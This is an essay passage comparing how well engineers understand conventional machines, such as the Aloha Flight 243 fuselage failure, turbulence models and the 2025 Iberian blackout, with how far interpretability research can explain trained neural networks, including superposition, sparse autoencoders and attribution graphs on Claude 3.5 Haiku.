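Kroll and Amodei disagree partly because they use the word "understand" differently. Kroll mostly means knowing a system's purpose and outcomes, while Amodei means knowing its internal mechanism. Amodei could accept much of what Kroll writes about design and measurement, since Anthropic knows what it built its systems for and how they score on tests. Kroll concedes that learning technologies are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level". He also claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanism, largely on the grounds that people design systems. That argument doesn't cover a model's individual weights, which nobody designs.

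They would still disagree if they agreed on the word. Kroll thinks that careful validation can often justify using a system whose precise mechanism nobody understands. Bloomfield and Rushby deny this for the most dangerous machines, because no feasible amount of testing can reveal failures that are rare enough. Kroll's idea of choice also fails to distinguish between two kinds of company. One skips the experiments and throws away the logs, so it has chosen not to understand its network. Another does everything anyone knows how to do and still cannot explain its network. This second company chose to use the network, perhaps wrongly, but did not choose its opacity.

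Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity for simulations, thinks that networks have an additional kind, which he calls "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that this means the quantities a network computes may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. If he is right, effort alone may not be enough to understand a network, because someone could patiently follow every step of its calculation and still have no concept that fits what it computes.

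Much of the dispute therefore depends on how complete the engineering models of conventional machines are, and how far researchers can explain trained networks. If airliners and power grids have many dangers that nobody has modelled, networks are less unusual than Amodei suggests. If researchers can describe a network's mechanism in terms engineers can use, Kroll's view looks even more plausible.

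The two sides also disagree about whether tests can replace understanding, and how dangerous a machine must be before tests are not enough. An explanation that is possible in principle is of little use to an injured driver who cannot pay for it. Finally, the two sides disagree about what the law should require. A regulator might insist on knowing how the machine works, or might accept good evidence of how it performs. A court might require the injured person to provide an explanation, or might make the manufacturer pay if it cannot provide one.

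## How much of a conventional machine is understood

Conventional machines also behave in ways that matter for safety but that no engineering model adequately describes. An aircraft, a power grid and a computer program are good test cases because people fail to understand them for different reasons.

### The aircraft that lost its roof

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 left Hilo, Hawaii, with 89 passengers and six crew. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, about 18 feet of the cabin's skin and structure broke away at 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots landed on Maui.

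Boeing had designed the aircraft so that a tear could not spread that far. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains that strips called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn aside, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out without endangering the rest of the fuselage. The design allowed for a 40-inch tear across two panels, because Boeing's engineers thought the worst damage would come from a broken engine blade. They tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as they expected. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they intended the aircraft to make, and no major cracks appeared.

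On early 737s, the trouble began where panels of skin overlapped and glue was supposed to carry the load from one panel to the next. *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, a case study from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports that workers had to keep the glue as cold as dry ice until shortly before they used it. If moisture condensed in the joint or the glue set too early, parts of the joint never stuck. Moisture then got in and corroded the metal, which opened the joint further and left the rivets to carry the load. The rivet holes had knife-thin edges that concentrated the stress, and small cracks started at many neighbouring holes at once. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. They had not foreseen that a row of tiny cracks could suddenly join into one long crack that the tear straps could not stop.

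Boeing's tests could hardly have revealed this. The blades made one big hole instead of a row of small cracks, and the section that engineers pressurised 150,000 times in a dry laboratory was new and properly glued. Boeing later tested an old airframe too, but its glue was sound and it had not flown in Hawaii's warm, salty air. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights in those conditions, averaging 24 minutes each.

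Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technological assumption that turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to hold it beforehand. Engineers learn nothing new about valves from a normal accident such as Three Mile Island, and the same combination of failures may never recur. But Downer argues that if the Aloha aircraft had disappeared over the ocean, others would surely have failed in the same way. Something like this happened with the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. One crashed into the Mediterranean in January 1954, and another broke up that April, before investigators had worked out that metal fatigue was cracking the aircraft's skin.

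Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, traces such accidents to a circularity in testing. Engineers can control only a limited number of conditions in a test, so they choose the ones that are relevant according to their theories. If a theory is wrong, the test may be wrong in the same way. Downer's other example is the Fukushima nuclear plant. Its designers were wrong about how large an offshore earthquake could be, and therefore about how high a tsunami could reach. Regulators relied on the same mistaken belief when they assessed the flood defences. Downer concedes in a footnote that seismologists may have known better by 2011, when the tsunami came, which weakens the example.

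The Aloha accident is not a pure example either, because the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme. Boeing had learned of corrosion in these joints in 1970, stopped using the glued design in 1972 and asked airlines in 1974 to look for fatigue cracks in them. In 1987 the FAA made some inspections compulsory, but only along one pair of joints, although airlines had also found cracks in others. Aloha scheduled its heavy maintenance by hours flown, but fuselage cracking depends mainly on the number of flights. The airline also split each heavy check into 52 packages, partly done overnight, so that aircraft would be ready the next morning. One passenger noticed a crack beside the door as she boarded but did not mention it to anyone until after the accident.

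The FAA, which the NTSB also faulted, concludes that people in the industry widely knew about the corrosion and cracking but did not fully understand what they implied. That seems about right. It was reasonable to believe that the tear straps would stop any tear, since tests and years of service supported it, but less reasonable to assume that somebody would notice the cracks. Downer uses Aloha more as an illustration than as evidence. His general argument is that if engineers have to rely on theories that might be false, some accidents will happen because a theory was false, and this doesn't depend on the Aloha case.

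Engineers learned from the investigation how small cracks link up, and regulators could then deal with the danger in aircraft that had never shown any sign of it. The FAA now requires evidence from full-scale fatigue tests that such cracking will not become widespread within a new design's planned life.

### Air that nobody can calculate in full

Engineers still cannot precisely predict fatigue in a working aircraft. Downer reports that aluminium alloys seem to fatigue under any stress at all, that inspectors cannot detect cracks shorter than about a millimetre, and that engineers describe even their most elaborate calculations as informed guesses. The airflow around the aircraft is a stranger problem, because physicists have known the right equations for it since the nineteenth century.

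The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid. They cover turbulence, the irregular swirling that makes smoke curl and aircraft shake. To solve them in full, however, a computer must follow every eddy, from the largest to the smallest. How far apart these sizes are depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is speed times length divided by the viscosity of the air:

largest eddy / smallest eddy ≈ Re^(3/4)

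For a whole airliner at cruising speed, the Reynolds number is roughly 100 million, so the largest eddies can be about a million times as wide as the smallest. A computer simulating all of them would need about a million points in each of three directions, or 10¹⁸ points. Storing only the pressure and three components of velocity at each point, with eight bytes per number, would take 32 million terabytes for a single instant. This is a crude estimate, and a more efficient grid needs fewer points, but still far too many for aircraft design.

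Engineers usually calculate the average flow instead. They split the velocity in each direction into an average and a fluctuation, such as u = U + u′ and v = V + v′, and average the equations. The fluctuations average to zero, but the equations also contain products of velocities, and the product of two fluctuations need not average to zero. If u′ and v′ are both +1 half the time and both −1 the rest, each averages 0, but u′v′ always equals 1. Averaging therefore leaves terms that nobody can calculate from the average flow alone. An exact equation for those terms contains more unknowns, and the exact equations for those unknowns contain still more, without end.

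Somebody has to stop the chain with an approximation. A widely used one treats the eddies as if they made the air stickier, and gives it an extra viscosity of

νₜ = 0.09 × k² / ε

where k is the energy of the fluctuations per kilogram of air and ε is the rate at which this energy turns into heat. The number 0.09 does not follow from the Navier–Stokes equations. Researchers chose it because it fits measurements of simple flows. In that respect it resembles a weight in a trained network, although the formula has only a handful of such numbers and everybody knows what each one is for.

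Approximate calculations of airflow work fairly well while air follows the surface of the wing, but are much less reliable when it breaks away, as it does in a stall. Aerodynamicists therefore measure stalls in wind tunnels and then in flight. For a safety margin, US rules require an airliner to approach the runway at no less than 1.23 times its reference stalling speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at that speed the wing could produce about one and a half times the lift it needs. Nobody has to calculate exactly how the air behaves in a stall as long as the aircraft stays well away from one.

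### Ninety seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. Both countries had good engineers, long experience and instruments all over the grid, so the investigation shows fairly well how much experts can learn about a large conventional system after it fails.

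Reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between a grid and the equipment attached to it without doing useful work, was central to the blackout. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to the ordinary power they produced, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate the effect. With a typical setting (a power factor of 0.98), a plant absorbs tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2, units of reactive power for every unit of ordinary power. In the 48 seconds after 12:32, large plants of this type cut their output by about 500 megawatts. They therefore absorbed about 100 fewer megavars of reactive power, and the voltage rose.

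At 12:32:57, a protective relay near Granada disconnected a transformer because of high voltage. The grid lost 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption, so the voltage rose again. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts followed within about two seconds. Each relay that disconnected a plant to protect it from high voltage raised the voltage at the others. By 12:33:24, Spain and Portugal had lost their last connection to the rest of Europe.

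ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* gives an idea of the work needed to explain those few seconds. Two weeks after the blackout, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel, which eventually had 49 members and met 16 times. It released a factual report in October 2025 and a 472-page final report on 20 March 2026, nearly eleven months after the blackout. More than 75 experts worked with over 300 gigabytes of data for the factual report alone, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

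The panel established the main sequence of events to the second and traced an oscillation earlier that day to converters in one part of southern Spain. It also found that the automatic defences failed because they cut off customers when there is too little generation, which could not stop a cascade that started with too much voltage. The panel then simulated what would have happened under different conditions. With more reserve capacity to absorb reactive power, the cascade might never have started. More inertia, the heavy rotating mass that resists sudden changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

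But the panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected before the collapse. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners said they had no fault records. The recorders' clocks were not synchronised well enough for investigators to put every event in order. About 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation either dropped quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons. Local network companies had no production data for units below one megawatt, mostly rooftop solar panels, though pv magazine reports that two inverter manufacturers volunteered aggregate figures. Paul McArdle, who runs WattClarity, wonders how complete the panel's diagram of root causes can be. An electrical engineer consulted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the data and methods were generally sound.

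Much of this ignorance had ordinary causes. In a conference talk about the investigation, Bruno Gouverneur described significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. The panel recommended a permanent data-sharing arrangement, so that lawyers would not have to negotiate one after the next blackout. It also wanted grid operators to save a common engineering model of the European grid immediately after any major event, because different experts may otherwise simulate slightly different grids.

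The tools operators commonly use calculate what the voltage on the main transmission lines would be after a possible failure, but Albustami and Taha point out that they don't consider the relay thresholds inside individual plants. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400-kilovolt grid there stood at 417.9 kilovolts, within the usual European limit of 420. An operator watching that number would have had little reason to expect a disconnection. Albustami and Taha's method calculates the voltage at each relay. They tried it on a simulated grid with 2,000 nodes that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, and it flagged every event that made a second plant disconnect within the time its relay needed to act. The real grid would be harder, since many relay settings are uncertain, but engineers would not need any new physics.

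Spain had also left very little margin for high voltage. Its rules sometimes allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, yet required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Some owners had set their relays to disconnect even earlier. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers before. The utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review and, as owners of power plants, may prefer to blame the grid operator, but the official panel also found causes much like those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, calls the blackout the first of its kind, which is true of the outcome, although specialists already knew about most of the causes.

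### Programs with every instruction in view

A program does not rust or contain unrecorded parts, and anyone with the source code can read every instruction. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why this is not enough to make software trustworthy. David Parnas had been on a panel advising the US Defense Department about computing for Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned, and in essays submitted with his resignation he argued that nobody could make the software for such a shield trustworthy.

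Engineers usually describe physical devices with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input changes the output only slightly. Wordyard (2007), a blog that discusses Parnas's essays, uses the volume knob on a radio as an example. If you know how loud the radio is at two settings, you can estimate the loudness in between. Software works in separate steps, so testing it at one setting doesn't guarantee how it will behave at the next. One wrong instruction can make a program behave well at settings 2 and 4 and fail completely at 3.

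Nobody can test every combination of settings in a large program, because the number of combinations grows too fast. A program with n independent on–off switches has 2ⁿ combinations. Ten switches give 1,024, and a computer that runs a million tests a second can try them all in about a thousandth of a second. For 30 switches it needs 18 minutes, for 50 it needs 36 years, and for 70 about 37 million years. One kilobyte of memory contains 8,192 such switches. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they contain far more repetition than programs do. Parnas observed that designers build chips largely from copies of a few simple circuits, which they can check separately.

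Physical machines can also change behavior abruptly, so they differ less sharply from software than Parnas suggests. A wing can lose lift within a few degrees of tilt, and in the Aloha fuselage many short cracks joined into a long one. Engineers can safely estimate what happens between two tests only if they know that no threshold lies between them. Programs contain many more thresholds than bridges do, but programmers wrote most of them explicitly in the code.

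Programmers also reduce the number of combinations by dividing a program into parts. Suppose a program has 40 switches. If any switch can affect any other, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations to check. If the programmer divides them into four groups of ten that cannot affect each other, checking each group separately takes only 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tests. This works only if the groups are truly separate, but a faulty instruction in one part may overwrite memory that another part uses. People can read all of a program and still disagree about whether this can happen, as experts did about Toyota's throttle software. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every combination at once, but it takes considerable work.

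Safety engineers disagree about how much to trust software that meets a safety standard. Holloway and Johnson write in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that, for almost any standard, when asked how much confidence it justifies, some respected expert will answer "beyond a reasonable doubt" and another "none at all". They also found no consensus about what a computer should record for accident investigators. The rules about what aircraft in general must record are clearer. When an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators had little hope of finding the cause until they recovered the flight recorders two years later. If a program's memory is lost in a crash, investigators may have all its instructions but not know which ones the computer was carrying out.

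Jonas and Kording had the opposite problem with the Atari processor, since they had a complete record of its activity but pretended not to have the design. Besides removing transistors, they looked for what made each one more active, which is a common way of studying brain cells. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot that the console had drawn on the screen. Like the transistors that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*, these take part in general calculations, some of which happen to influence the picture, but a neuroscientist who found a brain cell that behaved this way might well call it a brightness detector.

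Many neuroscientists believe that they mainly lack data, and the experiment challenged that belief. It also suggests that much of what people call understanding a conventional machine may be in its manual. Programmers sometimes work out what an undocumented program does from its machine code alone, but they already know how people tend to write programs. They expect loops, lists and error checks, and usually find them.

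### Margins and unknown gaps

Specialists can often work without a complete model because they know roughly where the gaps are and can leave a margin for them. US rules normally require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The extra half allows for many small errors, including some that nobody has thought of.

A margin helps only if engineers apply it to the right quantity and make it large enough. Boeing allowed for a single tear of up to 40 inches, but the danger came from many small cracks that together became longer than that. Spain's engineers knew that the right quantity was voltage, but the rules left almost no room between the highest voltage they allowed and the point at which generators could disconnect. Engineers don't always know what they don't know, but after both failures they could name the quantity that had mattered,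 measure it elsewhere and set a new limit.

With a trained network, it is often unclear which quantity should have the margin. A car company can test its braking network with pedestrians at 30 metres and 40 metres, but the network may be sensitive to something other than distance, such as the pattern on a coat. Oddly, Parnas's argument does not apply directly here. Most networks do compute continuous functions until the last step, when a program turns a score into a decision. For a suitable number L, two inputs x and y then satisfy

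|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

where f is the network's score and the vertical bars measure the size of a difference. If L is small, engineers can interpolate between tests, just as they do with the radio. But L may be enormous. If a network has 20 layers and each can double a difference, L may be as large as 2²⁰, which is about a million, and then a change of one millionth in the input could change the score by a whole unit. That is the worst case, and the network may behave much better on ordinary pictures. Engineers would need to know how much better, and on which pictures.

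Some gaps in trained networks resemble Boeing's. A network's test examples normally come from the same collection as its training examples. If nobody photographed wet roads at dusk, both sets leave them out, just as Boeing's design and its tests both left out badly glued joints in salty air. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident fits this well. He also expects such accidents to be more common in very new technologies, since aircraft became reliable partly because their makers stuck to materials they had used for decades. Developers who retrain a network every few weeks may keep some of what they learned from earlier versions, but they cannot assume that an old lesson still applies to the new weights.

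The harder gaps are the ones that remain after developers have collected the missing pictures. Engineers could test whether these are like the gaps in aerodynamics by trying to predict a network's failures. For example, they might predict that a network will miss more pedestrians as the contrast between coat and background falls, and give a limit below which nobody should rely on it. If the prediction holds in new cities, and again after retraining, they can set a safety margin for contrast, as they do for stalling speed. If serious failures keep occurring well inside the supposedly safe range, for reasons that differ from one version to the next, the comparison with aerodynamics is poor.

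It would also help to know whether an explanation of one fault applies to other networks. Knowing how cracks had linked up in one Boeing helped engineers inspect aircraft they had never seen. Researchers who find out why one network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle have learned something general only if that helps them find the same fault in other networks without starting again each time.

The most direct test would compare how well people can investigate the two kinds of machine. Researchers could build a hand-written braking controller and a trained network that performs about equally well, plant faults in both, and give separate teams the same time and money to find them. A third team could investigate the hand-written controller as bare machine code, with no comments, names or design documents. If this team did as badly as the network team, the missing design description would explain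 most of the difference between the first two teams, and better records of training might not help much because nobody ever wrote such a description for the weights. If the third team did much better than the network team, that would be good reason to think networks are harder to understand because of how they work inside.

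## How much of a trained network can be explained

A network's weights come with no design description, but researchers can study the trained network and try to write one. They have succeeded completely with a few very small networks. With large ones, they can sometimes explain part of how the network reached a particular answer.

### A network that adds

Neel Nanda and four colleagues explained a whole network in their 2023 paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network had a single layer and one task, which was to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, it gave 7 for 100 + 20.

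The network had learned to place each number on a circle. For a number a, it computed cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a handful of values of k, where k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then combined the results for the two numbers, a and b, using identities from school trigonometry. The score it gave each possible answer c was roughly the sum, over those values of k, of

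cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine in the sum is 1. If the network used only k = 1, the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. With k = 50 it would score −0.94, so using several values of k widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Removing any of these waves made the network much worse, while removing the rest of its activity did little harm.

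The researchers could recognise trigonometry in the network, although nobody had programmed it in. They could also check their account against every possible sum, because there are only 12,769.

### Three concepts in two neurons

A weight determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Knowing the weight is informative only if people know what the neurons stand for, and in large networks many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons.

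*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two neurons. The same numbers work for a tiny braking network that has to recognise pedestrians, shadows and fences. A pedestrian sets the two neurons to (1, 0), a shadow to (−0.5, 0.87) and a fence to (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these points form an equilateral triangle. If several are in view, the network adds their values.

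The network reads a concept back by multiplying the two neurons' values by that concept's pair of numbers, adding the products and replacing any negative result with zero. With only a pedestrian in view, the score for "pedestrian" is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The score for "shadow" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

| In view | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Pedestrian score | Shadow score | Fence score |
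|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fence | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and shadow | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two things are in view, the network detects both at half strength. When all three are, the patterns cancel and the network reacts as if the road were empty. The trick therefore depends on few concepts being present at once, which is called sparsity. Most inputs are sparse, since a sentence about Dallas is rarely also about soup and trigonometry.

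Suppose that the braking command depends on neuron 1 with a weight of 1. A pedestrian raises the command by 1, and a shadow or a fence lowers it by 0.5. Someone who reads that weight learns very little until they work out the three patterns.

Interference gets weaker as networks grow. When n concepts share d neurons, the largest overlap between two patterns can be no smaller than

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

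For three concepts in two neurons, this gives 0.5. For 10,000 concepts in 1,000 neurons, it gives about 0.03, so a large network could in principle store ten times as many concepts as it has neurons, with little confusion between concepts.

Anthropic researchers showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements, including triangles and pentagons, without anyone specifying them, but they wrote that it was very unclear what this implied for real networks.

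### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the concepts from the mixed-up neurons. To do this, they train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activity of the original network's neurons into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment.

Let h be the activity of the neurons at one point in the original network. The autoencoder computes feature values f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ, none of them negative, and tries to rebuild h from them:

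ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, which the autoencoder also learns. In its basic form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ, which the researchers choose. They also keep each pattern at a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the patterns large and the feature values tiny.

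The penalty matters because a longer list can rebuild the same activity in many ways. In the braking example, the feature values (1, 0, 0) rebuild the pedestrian's activity of (1, 0) exactly, and so do (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because equal amounts of all three patterns cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first list and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the list that contains only a pedestrian.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, often with help from another AI system. They can then strengthen or suppress it and see what changes. Lists of these features are still incomplete. Amodei mentions 30 million found in one medium-sized commercial network, which may contain a billion concepts.

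A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. A feature may combine thousands of neurons, each of which transforms its input in its own way, so the connections are hard to follow. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which imitate what a layer of neurons does to its input instead of only re-expressing the layer's activity. With transcoders, researchers can follow connections from one feature to another.

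### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic used an elaborate version of this idea to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language network released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers trained a transcoder with up to 30 million features and substituted it for Haiku's neurons to make a replacement network. Where the replacement's activity differed from the original's on a given prompt, they added an "error node" to make up the difference. An error node has no interpretation and stands for whatever the features failed to capture.

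The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features led to one output. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight that connects them. To use made-up numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight into a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5. The sums are this simple because the researchers held fixed the network's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on. They also removed weak features and arrows, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

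The introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The network might have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates features for saying a capital, and both lead to "Austin".

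A graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the network named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the network produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the network answered "Sacramento".

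The swap is strong evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not lead to Sacramento. But the graph also had direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the network seems to use a shortcut as well. An explanation that mentioned only Texas would therefore be true but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues found similar parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied.

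Haiku even does addition this way. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the rough size of the answer by one route and finds the last digit by another, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95. The small network's trigonometry fits in one formula, whereas Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's method as a set of rules of thumb that feed into one another.

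### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and write that even those examples show only a small fraction of the network's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer network. Without error nodes, the smaller network's replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original in half of cases. This was a hard test, because the researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In a representative graph for that network, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% began in error nodes. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which describes a later, more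 automated analysis of two "capitals" circuits, reports that 53% of the influence traced back to the prompt.

The graph can leave out the important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered it (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because a feature for words that follow "(B)" was active on the right answer. The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as right, because that step depended on attention. In another case, someone used odd spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error node, so nobody could trace how the network had detected the request.

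A safety investigator would care most about unusual inputs, because attackers deliberately write unusual requests and accidents often happen in unusual scenes. But an autoencoder or transcoder learns its features from ordinary data, so it probably describes these inputs least well.

### Networks that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid superposition from the start. They trained networks on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

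Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a network had to choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while it still performed well. They deleted a part by freezing it at its average activity. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

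One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and the researchers could describe it completely:

- One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
- Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- When the text has to close, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

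Their study of nested lists in Python is more impressive because it led to a prediction. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The network judged how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checking whether the average was above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly closes two lists. If the inner list is long and the text has 40 symbols, the average falls to 0.05 and the network closes only one.

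Gao and colleagues predicted this failure on long lists from the circuit, and then found it in the complete network. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on long lists too.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the individual weights in weight-sparse networks, far more than in an ordinary network. This is close to having a note beside each number, though the note would explain only what the weight does, not why anyone wanted it.

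Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems, and found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have also trained sparse networks to run alongside ordinary ones and translate their activity. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network made the ordinary one more likely to choose the wrong mark. The result is promising, but the ordinary network had only four layers.

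### Plausible but wrong

An explanation can be clear and convincing without being true of the network. One reason for doubt is that the features depend partly on the researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The larger they made the transcoder, the more specialised its features became. They therefore group related features by hand. This works in the Dallas example, but another researcher might choose a different group of features to represent "Texas".

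The method can also change the apparent order of events. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a transcoder that treated each layer separately showed a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features. The version Anthropic prefers merged them into one step. This merging makes its graphs easier to read, but the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism if the network really goes through several rounds in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

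The labels researchers give to features are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues report that they misread several addition features when they looked only at examples of text. For instance, they thought the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was for "the answer ends in 5". They could correct this by plotting the feature's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100, because there are only 10,000 of them. The same exhaustive check isn't possible for a feature involved in refusal, because nobody can list every request that a network ought to refuse.

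Researchers usually answer this objection by testing their accounts on the original network, as they did with California, and for the main steps this is a good answer. In the 18-layer network's graphs, the predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. But the predictions became much worse further along, as errors accumulated from layer to layer. Researchers also usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer at which the change had the most effect. Such tests can confirm that a "Texas" step exists, but they don't show that the rest of the graph is right.

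Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has a more basic objection: he thinks researchers misdiagnosed superposition and should study the neurons directly. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata found that it was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. He blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, where previously almost none were.

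His essay also covers language networks, and he claims that people can now understand most neurons in networks with up to trillions of weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, reports that neurons in language networks have concise descriptions and that people can predict when the neurons will be active.

In replies also reported by *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading system works, and Nanda did not think the essay changed the overall picture much. Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

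Cammarata and Hilton may both be right, because describing a neuron is much easier than explaining what thousands of them do together. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor in the Atari chip did, and still could not work out how it ran *Donkey Kong*. If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers could stop worrying that the features they find are products of the autoencoder, but they would still have to explain how the neurons produce an answer.

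### Narrower goals

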